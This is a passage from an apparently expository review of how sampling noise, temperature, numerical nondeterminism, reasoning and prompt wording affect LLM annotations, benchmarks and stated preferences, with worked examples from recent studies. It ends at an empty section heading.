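*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) builds on generalizability theory in a framework called *total evaluation error*. The name comes from "total survey error", a term in survey research that covers mistakes at every stage of a survey. Messing estimates separate effects for the item under evaluation, the prompt wording, the temperature and the model, along with their pairwise interactions and the noise between repeats. Messing treats items and wordings as random effects, and temperatures and models as fixed effects because researchers usually choose them deliberately.

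One application uses AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit organisation MLCommons. Four models answered 36 of its test prompts, and Messing dropped three refusals, which left 141 answers. Three other models acted as judges and classified each answer as safe or unsafe. Each judge used five wordings of the judging prompt at three temperatures and repeated every combination eight times, for a total of 50,760 judgments.

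Disagreement between judges about particular answers accounted for 44.2% of the variance in the individual judgments, the largest share. This figure excludes differences in the judges' average strictness. Noise between repeats accounted for 28.5%, and the effect of wording on particular answers for 4.0%.

Messing then repeated the analysis on a different scale, replacing each probability p with the logarithm of its odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which is also called a logit. The judges' disagreement about particular answers now made up 87.0% of the variance, repeat noise 1.8%, and the effect of wording on particular answers 2.8%. Messing emphasises that the largest component is the same on both scales. But whether repeat noise exceeds the effect of wording depends on the scale, because repeat noise is seven times as large on the probability scale and smaller on the logit scale.

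The shares move so much because the judges rated 94% of the answers safe, and the logit scale stretches differences near 0 and 1. Going from 94% to 99% is about nine times as far on that scale as going from 50% to 55%. Analysts also set the sampling variance on the logit scale to π²/3, or about 3.29, by convention instead of estimating it, so its share falls whenever the other components grow.

A preference study could run into the same problem. Suppose a model picks the library 99% of the time under half the wordings and 89% under the rest. On the probability scale, the prompt variance is 0.0025 out of a total of 0.0564, or about 4%. On the logit scale, it is about 1.57 out of 4.86, or 32%. Both figures are correct. Messing prefers probabilities because they are easier to interpret, while the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter starts from log-odds because independent effects add on that scale. The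 wording-driven model has no finite prompt variance on the logit scale, because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite. Percentages from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same scale.

Estimates of the two kinds of variation also have to describe the same quantity. Repeat noise made up more than a quarter of the variance in individual judgments, but less than 0.5% of the variance in the average safety rate, because averaging over so many judgments removes nearly all of it. Averaging doesn't remove disagreement between judges if the study uses only one judge.

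Collecting more data under a single set-up can make the conclusions worse. Messing tested this with 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two model answers is better. Model judges scored the same comparisons under several prompts. With 2,000 comparisons but only one judge and one prompt, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts just 78% of the time. More comparisons narrowed the interval around that set-up's result but didn't bring the result closer to the average.

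The estimate of prompt variance can also depend heavily on which prompts are included. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, prompt effects accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score across four wordings. Messing had excluded a fifth wording because it didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, and many of their responses were cut off. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the share to 70%. Messing also notes that paraphrases written by a language model may resemble one another more than those different researchers would write, which would make prompt variance look too small.

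These studies measure judgments and test answers, not preferences. In the safety study, a judge applies a given standard to someone else's answer, and most of the answers were clearly safe, so wording had little chance to change the verdict. A model choosing between a library and a pool has no such standard. The same method can be used to study preferences, but the small effect of wording in Messing's safety data is not evidence that stated preferences are equally stable.

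Even for judgments, the share of variance due to noise differed between response formats. Messing had three models judge political texts both by rating each text from 1 to 5 and by choosing between two texts. Noise between repeats made up 9.1% of the variance in the ratings and 31.4% of the variance in the choices. This is not a clean test of the format, because the set-ups differed in other respects and differences between the texts accounted for much less of the variance in the choices. Still, the results suggest that researchers shouldn't apply noise estimates from rating tasks to forced choices.

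### Where authors draw the line

Researchers disagree about which changes count as repeats. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) separates agreement between repeated samples, between prompts and between models. It also distinguishes a vague definition of the thing being measured from surface features such as wording and option order. Similarly, Kishore counts a rewording that adds a criterion to the grading instructions as a different measuring instrument and leaves it out of the prompt variance.

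Wang groups the sources differently. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, "prediction noise" is the variation in a model's answers to a given test question, and "data noise" comes from which questions are in the test. Prediction noise includes random sampling, but Wang also lists prompt formatting, the method of extracting the answer and the random seed used in training as possible sources. This grouping suits someone who wants to know how much a test score might vary for any reason other than the choice of questions, but it doesn't separate sampling variance from prompt variance, because both count as prediction noise. If a researcher drew a wording at random for every sample, the coin-flipping, wording-driven and leaning models would all have a prediction noise of 0.25.

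## What does repeating the same prompt measure?

When a model answers with a single token, a researcher who can see its scores can calculate the sampling variance without collecting any repeats. Suppose the score for the library's letter exceeds the score for the pool's letter by d. If she counts only answers that pick one of the two, the choice probability for the library at temperature T is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

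The software divides every score by T, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of the result, and gives each token a probability in proportion. Between two tokens, only the gap in scores matters. For a gap of 1:

| Temperature | Chance of picking the library | Sampling variance | Chance that two answers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 0.235 | 47% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.105 | 21% |
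| 0.2 | 99% | 0.007 | 1% |

Every row uses the same model and prompt, and the model favours the library in each. Changing only the temperature moves the disagreement rate from 47% to 1%. An experimenter who knows the temperature can calculate the gap from the choice probability, but at a low temperature she will probably see ten identical answers, from which she can conclude only that the gap is not small.

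Temperature also changes the prompt variance. Suppose a second wording reverses the gap, from 1 to −1. At a temperature of 1, the two wordings give choice probabilities of 73% and 27%, and the prompt variance is 0.053, about a fifth of the total. At 0.2, they give 99% and 1%, and the prompt variance is 0.243, or 97% of the total. The wording changes the scores by the same amount at both temperatures. So a claim that one source of variation is larger than the other holds only for the temperature used in the measurement.

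The same temperature can also produce different amounts of noise in different models, because some models spread their scores more widely. In the portfolio experiment by Buchanan and Foster, an advantage worth one percentage point of return widened the score gap by about 1.48 in Google's Gemma 4 31B but only 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B. With that advantage and a temperature of 1, Gemma would pick the better portfolio 81% of the time and Llama 51%. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports a similar contrast between models predicting people's survey answers. Over ten runs at a temperature of 0.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one survey question and 0.77 on the other.

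Other settings, such as *top-p*, can also change the noise. Top-p discards unlikely tokens before the draw, keeping the smallest set whose combined probability passes a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, a 95-to-5 split becomes 100 to 0. Buchanan and Foster switched top-p off for this reason, although *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) found that top-p had little effect on how repeatable answers were.

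### Repeats without memory

Buchanan and Foster prove that this way of drawing a token is equivalent to adding a random disturbance to each score and picking the highest total:

total for a token = score + T × random disturbance

The disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve with a fixed shape. This is a fixed-utility model in which the scores are the constant values and the temperature is the size of the noise. Economists who study people have to assume a shape for the noise, but here the software sets it.

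The proof applies to any model that draws tokens this way, including one with no stable preferences. It guarantees constant values only within one prompt, and another prompt may produce different scores.

Unlike a person, a model in a fresh conversation has no memory of its earlier answers. People also carry lasting habits from one test to the next. In *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning* (2026), people who retook a set of reasoning tasks resembled their earlier selves more than they resembled other participants. A model's lasting tendencies are already part of its choice probability. Unless the company updates the model, pairs of answers to the same prompt should disagree equally often whether they are collected a minute or a month apart.

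Birnbaum's method detects changing preferences in people from the extra disagreement between sessions. One-token answers to an unchanged prompt have no such extra disagreement, so repetition alone can't detect this kind of preference instability in a model.

### Rankings at different temperatures

Mazeika and colleagues re-estimated the values for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at different temperatures. For both models, the average values of the outcomes correlated above 0.99 across temperatures.

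This shows that the overall ranking was not a product of one particular temperature. But the formula predicts roughly this result, because changing the temperature scales all the score gaps by the same factor, and a correlation ignores uniform scaling. The check also used the same question throughout, so it can't show that the values would hold under a new wording. And because the outcomes ranged from trivial gifts to global disasters, the correlation could stay very high even if many closely ranked outcomes swapped places.

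The number of samples mattered more than the temperature, at least for GPT-4o. This is plausible because if the model has a 73% chance of choosing an option, the share observed in the usual ten answers will typically be off by about 14 percentage points.

Temperature has a less consistent effect in Helzner (2026), *2×2 Factorial Synthesis*. Helzner had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort insurance claims and choose between gambles, and estimated how closely their choices followed expected utility, which weighs each outcome by its probability. If temperature only adds noise, the choices should follow expected utility less closely as temperature rises. The estimated probability of such a decline was above 98% on both tasks for GPT-4o, but 56% on the insurance task and 77% on the gambles for Claude.

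The two models may differ less than these figures suggest. Helzner tested GPT-4o at temperatures up to 1.5 but Claude only up to 1. Without the 1.5 setting, GPT-4o's figure for the gambles also drops to 77%. Helzner calls the analysis exploratory and notes that the same temperature can produce different amounts of randomness in the two companies' models.

At temperature zero, GPT-4o's sensitivity on the insurance task was about 128 and Claude's about 28. This setting removes nearly all the sampling noise from both models, so most of the difference must come from something else, such as choices that consistently depart from expected utility. A fitted "noise" parameter can therefore include behaviour that isn't random.

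### Reading the scores directly

For seven open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster calculated the choice probabilities directly from the models' scores. Several tokens can stand for the same letter (Llama has seven for A, including some in lower case and some with a leading space), so they added up the probabilities of each letter's tokens. For the Claude and GPT models, they had to ask each question 20 to 50 times. With 20 answers and a true rate of 73%, the estimated rate is still typically off by about 10 percentage points.

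They used the probabilities to test six conditions, or axioms, that a stable set of values should satisfy.

| Axiom | What a perfect score of 1 requires | Scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All the probability falls on the listed letters | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Two copies of one portfolio get equal probability | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk gets the larger probability | 1.00 for all |
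| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Continuity | As a portfolio gradually changes from worse than another to better, there is a point where the two are equally likely | 1.00 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.12 to 0.92 |

Each token has only one score within a single prompt, so transitivity and independence hold automatically there and can be tested only by comparing scores from different prompts. The low scores for independence show that adding a worse third option often changed the gap between the original two, which repeating either prompt would not have revealed. For a single comparison, an independence score of 0.12 would mean that the odds changed by a factor of about 15.

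Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not. A choice probability of 90% is therefore good evidence of which option a model favours under that prompt, but weaker evidence of how strongly it would favour that option under other prompts.

Direct scores also show how much variation remains without sampling. Buchanan and Foster fitted a simple rule in which value rises with return and falls with risk. It explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' score gaps. Each prompt always gave the same scores, so the remaining 2% to 11% must come from features of the choice that the rule leaves out, not from sampling noise. A researcher studying people, who reveal only their choices, might easily have counted this variation as random error.

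The fitted rule suggested that all twelve models were averse to risk, though the strength of the aversion varied almost fourfold. Temperature doesn't affect this estimate, because it scales the effects of risk and return equally and the estimate depends on their ratio. The estimate describes only the models' immediate answers, and Buchanan and Foster don't assume that the same preference would hold after a long chain of reasoning.

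### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero hides a model's uncertainty without removing it, because the scores stay the same. In practice, repeating a prompt at this setting sometimes still gives different answers. Computers round after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps can affect the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but cancelling the two large numbers first gives 0.1.

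The same prompt may get slightly different scores at quiet and busy times because servers group requests from different users into batches. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which numbers are added. Thinking Machines Lab found that this is the main cause of the variation. Another common explanation is that processors working in parallel finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab ran the same large multiplication a thousand times on a graphics chip and got identical results.

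In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small Qwen model on the same text, first alone and then in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 predictions, or 0.19%. In every case, the two highest scores were within 0.05 of each other. When they ran the text alone a second time, nothing changed.

A gap of 0.05 corresponds to a split of about 51 to 49 at a temperature of 1. For a one-token choice between a library and a pool, this noise would matter only if the two options were almost equally likely. The risk of a changed answer grows when the computer stores numbers less precisely. In a comparison of three number formats, the top token changed 320 times in the coarsest, 45 times in the middle one and never in the most precise. In the coarsest format, about one disturbance in a thousand exceeded 0.375, which is enough to reverse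 a 59-to-41 split.

Text length also mattered. For one model, batching changed none of the scores at 512 tokens but more than half of them at 256. A researcher who tests a long wording and a short one might find that one gives more repeatable answers for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

The same disturbances occur above temperature zero, where they can alter the probabilities from which the software draws (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026). The effect is usually small for one-token answers. At a temperature of 1, moving the gap by 0.05 changes a choice probability by at most about one percentage point.

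Engineers can remove the server effect, but the model then runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that does this with an average slowdown of about 34%. It also lets users set a *seed*, a starting number that fixes the sequence of random draws. A seed alone doesn't guarantee the same answer because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, it controls the draws but not the arithmetic behind the scores. With both controls, a researcher can reproduce any single answer exactly. To estimate a choice probability, though, she has to change the seed for each repeat, or she will keep getting the same draw.

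### When the model reasons first

When a model reasons before it answers, its choice probability is an average over all the arguments it might write:

P(library) = sum of P(argument) × P(library after that argument)

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the model writes about exercise 40% of the time and always concludes in favour of the pool. It writes about reading 30% of the time and running costs the other 30%, and both arguments always lead to the library, so it picks the library 60% of the time. If we treat the choice of argument as a single draw, lowering the temperature to 0.2 makes the exercise argument, already the most likely, come up 68% of the time, and the model usually picks the pool. The change in temperature has reversed the model's preference, which can't happen when each option has one token and the model answers immediately.

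Reading the scores for the final letter wouldn't solve the problem. By the end of any one argument, this model puts virtually all its probability on one answer, so the scores would look like a strong preference for whichever option that argument supported. The experimenter would need repeated runs to see the 60-to-40 split. The argument works like extra prompt text that the model wrote, so repeats can differ much as answers to different prompt variants do, even though the experimenter didn't change the prompt.

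Small numerical effects can also build up over a long answer. If each token had a 0.2% chance of changing, a 300-token answer would have a 45% chance of at least one change. In one test on school mathematics problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed at least one token in 53.8% of the answers. Many such changes may not affect the final answer, but an early one can change the reasoning that follows.

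So far, asking a model to reason seems to make its stated opinions slightly less repeatable. In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) asked ten models each opinion question five times at their default settings. They scored repeatability from 0 to 1, based on how far apart the answers were on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Asking the models to reason first lowered the score for nine of the ten, by 0.01 to 0.04. Kour and colleagues found no consistent rise in refusals or invalid answers that could explain the drop. They suggest that the models reasoned differently on different runs, or that reasoning raised conflicting considerations.

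Comparisons like this change the prompt as well as the amount of reasoning. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) asked the same preference question in both conditions, but it told models without reasoning to reply with only a letter, and models with reasoning to take their time and finish with a line giving their answer. The change in instructions could account for part of any difference between the two conditions.

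*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping the prompt fixed and switching reasoning on or off through each company's settings. Five models judged 100 moral scenarios three times in each mode. Within a mode, each model gave inconsistent verdicts on at most seven scenarios. Turning reasoning on changed the majority verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and on 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because a model that is evenly split on a scenario will change its majority verdict half the time anyway. The average amount of reasoning ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen, so the results are weak evidence of which model is more sensitive to reasoning.

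Reasoning may still make preferences more coherent in other ways. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) tested 29 models and found that their answers to survey questions about risk predicted their choices in dilemmas, and did so more strongly when the models reasoned more. Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The models' choices became less noisy, following return and risk more closely, but their estimated aversion to risk, the preference being measured, also changed.

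Reasoning models can also give different answers to the same question when it has a correct answer. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sent identical logic questions to models twice. GPT-5 gave the same answer 93.7% of the time and GPT-5-mini 75.1%. When two answers to a logic question differ, at least one must be wrong, but with different answers about the library and the pool, it's possible that both are mistakes or that neither is.

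## Which is larger, sampling noise or the effect of the prompt?

In most studies that measured both sampling noise and prompt effects in the same models, changing the prompt altered more answers than repeating it. But the comparisons were rarely fair. Some researchers repeated their prompts at temperature zero, which removes nearly all the sampling noise. Others changed the prompts so much that a model with stable preferences could reasonably have answered differently.

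### Repeats and rewordings in the same models

In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, Lee (2026) reported one of the widest gaps. Lee collected 366,120 forced choices from eight models at temperature zero. Part of the study covered ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Each prompt set two values against each other, such as security and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), and specified a professional field, the severity of the situation and how soon someone had to decide. The model then had to invent a dilemma that fitted these conditions and make a choice in it. Lee used five versions of each prompt, and the model wrote a new story for each.

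All five choices agreed for 57.4% to 69.2% of the conditions, depending on the model. When Lee sent some of the prompts again three to four weeks later, the models repeated their earlier choice 91.7% to 98.6% of the time. Lee gives only these ranges, not each model's rates, so readers can't tell whether the models that changed most between stories were also the least repeatable. Lee concludes that unstable choices come mainly from how a story frames the dilemma and only a little from random noise.

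Setting these percentages side by side exaggerates the gap, because five answers have more chances to disagree than two. When four of the five choices agree, 6 of the 10 possible pairs match, and when only three agree, 4 of the 10 match. A model with full agreement on 57.4% of conditions must therefore match itself in 74% to 83% of pairs of stories, and a model with 69.2% in 82% to 88%. So two stories led to different choices 12% to 26% of the time, compared with 1% to 8% for two runs of the same prompt. (Lee also reports that at least three of the five choices agreed every time, and takes this as confirmation of genuine preferences. With two options and five choices, at least three always agree.)

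The temperature is a bigger problem. At zero, the retest was bound to look stable, so Lee's figures can't show how often the same models would contradict themselves at a temperature of 1. They do show that the changes between stories were mostly not random, so something in the prompts or the stories changed the models' choices. That difference may have been relevant to the choice, since two dilemmas with the same deadline and severity can still involve different reasons for putting security first. Outsiders can't check whether it was, because Lee hasn't released the scenario texts.

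The timing of the retest is also unclear. Lee lists 9 and 10 April 2026 as the access dates for two of the models and 10 April as the end of the study period, which leaves no time for a three-week wait.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured sampling noise at a temperature of 1 for the nine open-weight models of the twelve models they studied. They used ten questions from an international survey of values, on subjects such as trust, national pride and abortion. Social scientists use the answers to place countries on a two-dimensional "cultural map", and other researchers have placed language models on the same map. Nguyen and Ahmad wanted to know whether a model's position on the map can be distinguished from sampling noise.

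For each model and question, they calculated three standard deviations. The *seed* figure comes from asking one prompt ten times with different random seeds. The *prompt* figure comes from asking the question once under each of 30 system prompts, which are instructions placed before the question. These combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as an average human being or a typical person. The third figure measures how much the models' average answers to the question differ from one another, which is the signal a cultural comparison depends on. Nguyen and Ahmad then combined the three:

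noise-to-signal ratio = (seed + prompt) / between models

Suppose a model's answers on a ten-point scale vary by 0.5 across seeds and 1.5 across prompts, and the models' averages vary by 1.6. The ratio of the combined seed and prompt variation to the variation between models is 2.0 / 1.6, or 1.25. When this ratio is above 1, a single answer can't reliably distinguish the model from the group's average.

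The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question that Nguyen and Ahmad could test. They could not test three other pairs because a model refused to answer. The median ratio was 0.87 and the highest was 5.56. The ratio exceeded 1 on nine of the ten questions for Yi-6B, six for GPT-4o, two for GPT-4o-mini and none for Qwen2.5-3B.

Most of this noise seems to have come from the prompts, since Nguyen and Ahmad describe the part due to seeds as generally modest. Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between real countries. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its original one under 25 of the 29 other system prompts. Many of these changes were probably small, since its answers had a standard deviation of only 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

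Several features of the design make the prompt look more important than it would in an even comparison. The open-weight models answered the repeated prompt at a temperature of 1 but the 30 different prompts at zero, where a slight change in the scores can change the answer. Claude's seed figure is zero by construction because Nguyen and Ahmad used deterministic settings. They did this because Anthropic's interface has no seed setting, but collecting repeats at a normal temperature doesn't require one. The two OpenAI models apparently ran at their default temperature throughout, and they gave only one answer per prompt, so the prompt figure will include some of their sampling noise.

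The count of 49 also depends on adding the standard deviations. Independent sources of noise partly cancel, so their combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example above, that gives 1.58 instead of 2.0, and the ratio falls from 1.25 to just under 1. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as an upper limit on the noise, but some of the 49 pairs might pass under the square-root rule.

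The 30 prompts also weren't all paraphrases of one another. Three of them, one in each tone, described the respondent as a world citizen, which could reasonably change an answer about national pride. Even the wording of a survey question affected its estimated noise. Nguyen and Ahmad had first asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, to get around one model's refusals. When they restored the survey's own wording, the median ratio for that question dropped from 1.45 to 0.95.

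### Larger than chance, but no larger than a paraphrase

DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical exam questions when researchers switched the patient's gender, but it also changed 14.1% of its answers when they paraphrased a single sentence. The similarity between these rates weakens the first result as evidence of bias. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that researchers should compare the effect of any edit with the effect of an edit that shouldn't matter.

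Yang and colleagues' main experiment used 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, or needed resources such as tests or a specialist. They edited the descriptions in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing all signs of gender, adding hesitant phrases such as "maybe", or adding emphatic language and exclamations. With two Llama 3.1 models, this gave 24 combinations of edit, question and model.

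They first tested whether the edits changed the answers more than repeated sampling did. Each model answered the original and the edited prompt ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. If an edit had no effect, all twenty answers would come from the same distribution, and shuffling them between the two prompts would produce differences as large as the real one. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the real difference was significantly larger than the shuffled ones.

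The other test compared the edits with paraphrases. For every edit, another language model reworded the original description, with the goal of changing about the same share of tokens as the edit did. To match a one-word change of gender, for instance, it replaced "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense". Only 2 of the 14 effects were significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase, and both came from adding emphatic language to the smaller model's prompts.

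An edit can change a model's answers by more than sampling noise but no more than a trivial rewording would. Suppose a model recommends a clinic visit in 80% of its answers, and in 60% after the patient's gender is changed. With enough repeats, the drop is clearly more than chance. But if swapping "somewhat" for "fairly" also lowers the rate to 60%, the drop is no evidence that gender itself affects the recommendation. Repeated sampling can show that two prompts have different choice probabilities, but finding out whether the meaning of the edit mattered requires a comparison with other edits.

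The drop from 14 to 2 overstates how much the paraphrases alone explain, because the two tests also use different statistics. The first compared ten sampled answers per prompt. The second used five measures, two based on token probabilities and three on the majority of three sampled answers, and tested whether the edit had a larger effect than the paraphrase on average, which is harder to establish with 100 patients. Yang and colleagues don't estimate how many of the 12 failures are due to the different statistics. They acknowledge that rewording a medical description may slightly change its meaning, which would make the second test too strict. But when a paraphrase missed its target for the number of tokens changed, it nearly always changed too few, which should have made the test easier to pass.

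Whether an effect exceeds sampling noise also depends on how noisy the model is. On the question about managing at home, swapping gender changed the two Llama models' answers by almost the same amount. The change counted as significant only for the larger model, whose repeated answers varied less than half as much as the smaller model's. A higher temperature could have made the same effect undetectable in the larger model too.

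A prompt change can also have a real effect that is smaller than the typical effect of a paraphrase. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 short biographies and asked whether each described a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20 across biographies, so this change reversed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. Counting only reversed answers would have shown almost no effect, but averaging the log-odds over thousands of biographies showed it clearly because the shift was consistently in one direction.

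The main experiment concerned medical judgments, so its counts are weak evidence of how often rewording would change a model's preferences. The same two comparisons would still be useful in a preference study. If a new frame changes the choice between a library and a pool no more than a paraphrase does, the researcher has no grounds for saying that the model responded to the frame's meaning.

### How different are the prompts?

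Even among paraphrases, the size of the prompt effect depends on how much of the wording changes. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the smaller Llama model changed its answers about managing at home 14% of the time, up from 6%. Sampling noise might therefore be larger than the prompt effect in a study with light paraphrases but smaller in a study of the same model with heavy ones.

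Product recommendations are closer to preference than medical judgments are, because a request for gift ideas has no correct answer. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed several sets of brand recommendations by models and counted the brands named in each answer. One set contained answers from three models to 250 different questions about five industries, with each model answering each question five times. Another contained answers to five versions of one question about Valentine's Day gifts. For that set, the analysis used only Google's Gemini, which answered each version ten times, because the other two models named almost no brands.

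Żatuchin measured reliability, the share of the variance in average counts that comes from lasting differences between the prompts rather than noise between repeats. With five repeats per prompt, reliability was 0.96 for the 250 questions but only 0.27 for the five gift questions.

A reliability of 0.27 with five repeats implies that sampling noise, the variance between repeats, was more than 13 times the variance between versions of the same question. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.52, but even at 0.52 sampling noise would have been four to five times as large as the variance between versions. Across the 250 unrelated questions, sampling noise was only about a fifth of the variance between prompts and models.

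This is the clearest case here of sampling noise exceeding the effect of the prompt, but it rests on 50 answers from one model. The records don't show whether the temperature was 0.3 or 0.7. The five versions of the prompt weren't pure paraphrases, because some were about gifts for men and others about gifts for women. The number of brands in an answer also doesn't measure preference, since a model could name ten new brands every time, or always put the same brand first in lists of varying length. Żatuchin, whose company sells software for this kind of measurement, corrected an earlier version of the paper after finding that some of its results came from artificial data.

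Another paper on brands, *Where Does the Noise Come From?* (Żatuchin, 2026), varied the query language, a larger change than most paraphrases. It analysed 12,933 answers about 20 brands in eight languages. An automatic classifier scored how positive each answer sounded and rated 92% of them exactly neutral. Query language accounted for 26.5% of the variance in these scores, and the choice among 15 prompts for 1.1%. Some of the effect of language may come from the classifier, which had to judge text in all eight languages. Most of the remaining variance combined repeat noise with effects specific to particular brands, languages and prompts, so the full data can't show how large the repeat noise was.

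### High correlations alongside frequent reversals

Mazeika and colleagues found little effect of the prompt in the study that comes closest to measuring preferences directly. Their versions of the prompt included translations and rewordings of the question, changes to its spelling and labels, and versions that placed it after long excerpts of software code. They estimated the average values that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave to a set of outcomes under each version, and correlated the values from different versions. They report strong correlations throughout and conclude that the values are robust.

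A strong correlation still leaves room for many reversals. If the values under two wordings both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the share of pairs of outcomes that swap places is

share reversed = arccos(r) / π

with the angle in radians. At a correlation of 0.99, this is 4.5%. A set of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs, so the two wordings would disagree about which outcome is better in roughly 5,600 of them. At 0.95, they would disagree about one pair in ten.

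The reversals are most common between outcomes of similar value. The table shows the chance that a pair swaps places, by the gap between their values under the first wording. Gaps are measured in standard deviations of the values across all outcomes.

| Gap between the outcomes | Chance of reversal at a correlation of 0.99 | Chance of reversal at a correlation of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% | 41% |
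| 0.25 | 11% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 1 | almost 0% | 2% |

These are changes in which outcome has the higher average value. Individual answers would vary more, because sampling noise comes on top.

A correlation also depends on how much the values of the included outcomes vary. Suppose a new wording randomly moves each outcome's value up or down by about 0.33 standard deviations. Over the full range of outcomes, the original and new values would have a correlation of 0.95. In a study limited to outcomes a quarter as spread out, the same shifts would reduce the correlation to about 0.6, even though the model is no more sensitive to wording. The outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used ranged from a kayak to an asteroid strike, so almost any model that keeps such extremes in order will have a high correlation. They compared their results with randomly generated values, but a model could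 comfortably beat that baseline while still changing many of its choices between outcomes it values similarly.

In another experiment, they had a model answer as various American politicians and compared the resulting values. The correlation between the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was 0.98, and between the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump it was 0.13. A prompt that asks for a different character can evidently change a model's values almost completely. The 0.98 correlation also shows that values meant to belong to different people can be nearly identical by this measure.

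Correlations also miss changes that affect every answer equally, which partly explains why studies of survey answers reach gloomier conclusions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer scale and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text of an answer. They ran each query three times at temperature zero and averaged the results, which kept sampling noise low, but they did not estimate its size. They measured how far the average answer moved. On a scale from 0 to 1, it often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of people's average answers across countries.

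A format that raised every answer by 0.15 would fail this test but still correlate perfectly with the original. The two studies also differ in what a shift is compared with. National averages lie close together, so a modest shift can exceed the differences between them, whereas the outcomes in the study by Mazeika and colleagues lie far apart. Both studies could therefore be right about the same model.

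Khan and colleagues also tested one of the best-known findings of Mazeika and colleagues, that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o favoured some of the 11 countries over others. When the researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. The model may have been nearly indifferent, with the forced choice magnifying small leanings, or its training may have taught it to avoid ranking lives whenever it can. In either case, these comparisons are much more sensitive to the prompt than a high correlation over hundreds of varied outcomes would suggest.

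Lee's results fit the same pattern. The models were most consistent across stories when universalism competed with hedonism, which ranked near the bottom for most of them. They were least consistent when universalism competed with security, the other top-two value for seven of the eight models. Lee suggests this is because the two values are closely related in Schwartz's theory, but it may be because the models valued them about equally.

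An earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), tested models on about 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics in four languages. The models' answers changed relatively little between paraphrases, between translations, and between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question. They changed more on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving, as one would expect if the models leaned only slightly one way on the controversial topics.

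Moore and colleagues also found that large models were at least as consistent as their 165 human participants. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the models' consistency from token probabilities, which contain no sampling noise, but measured each person's from a single answer to each paraphrase. One slip therefore made a person look inconsistent, while random sampling had no effect on the models' results.

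## Does always picking the first option show indifference or bias?

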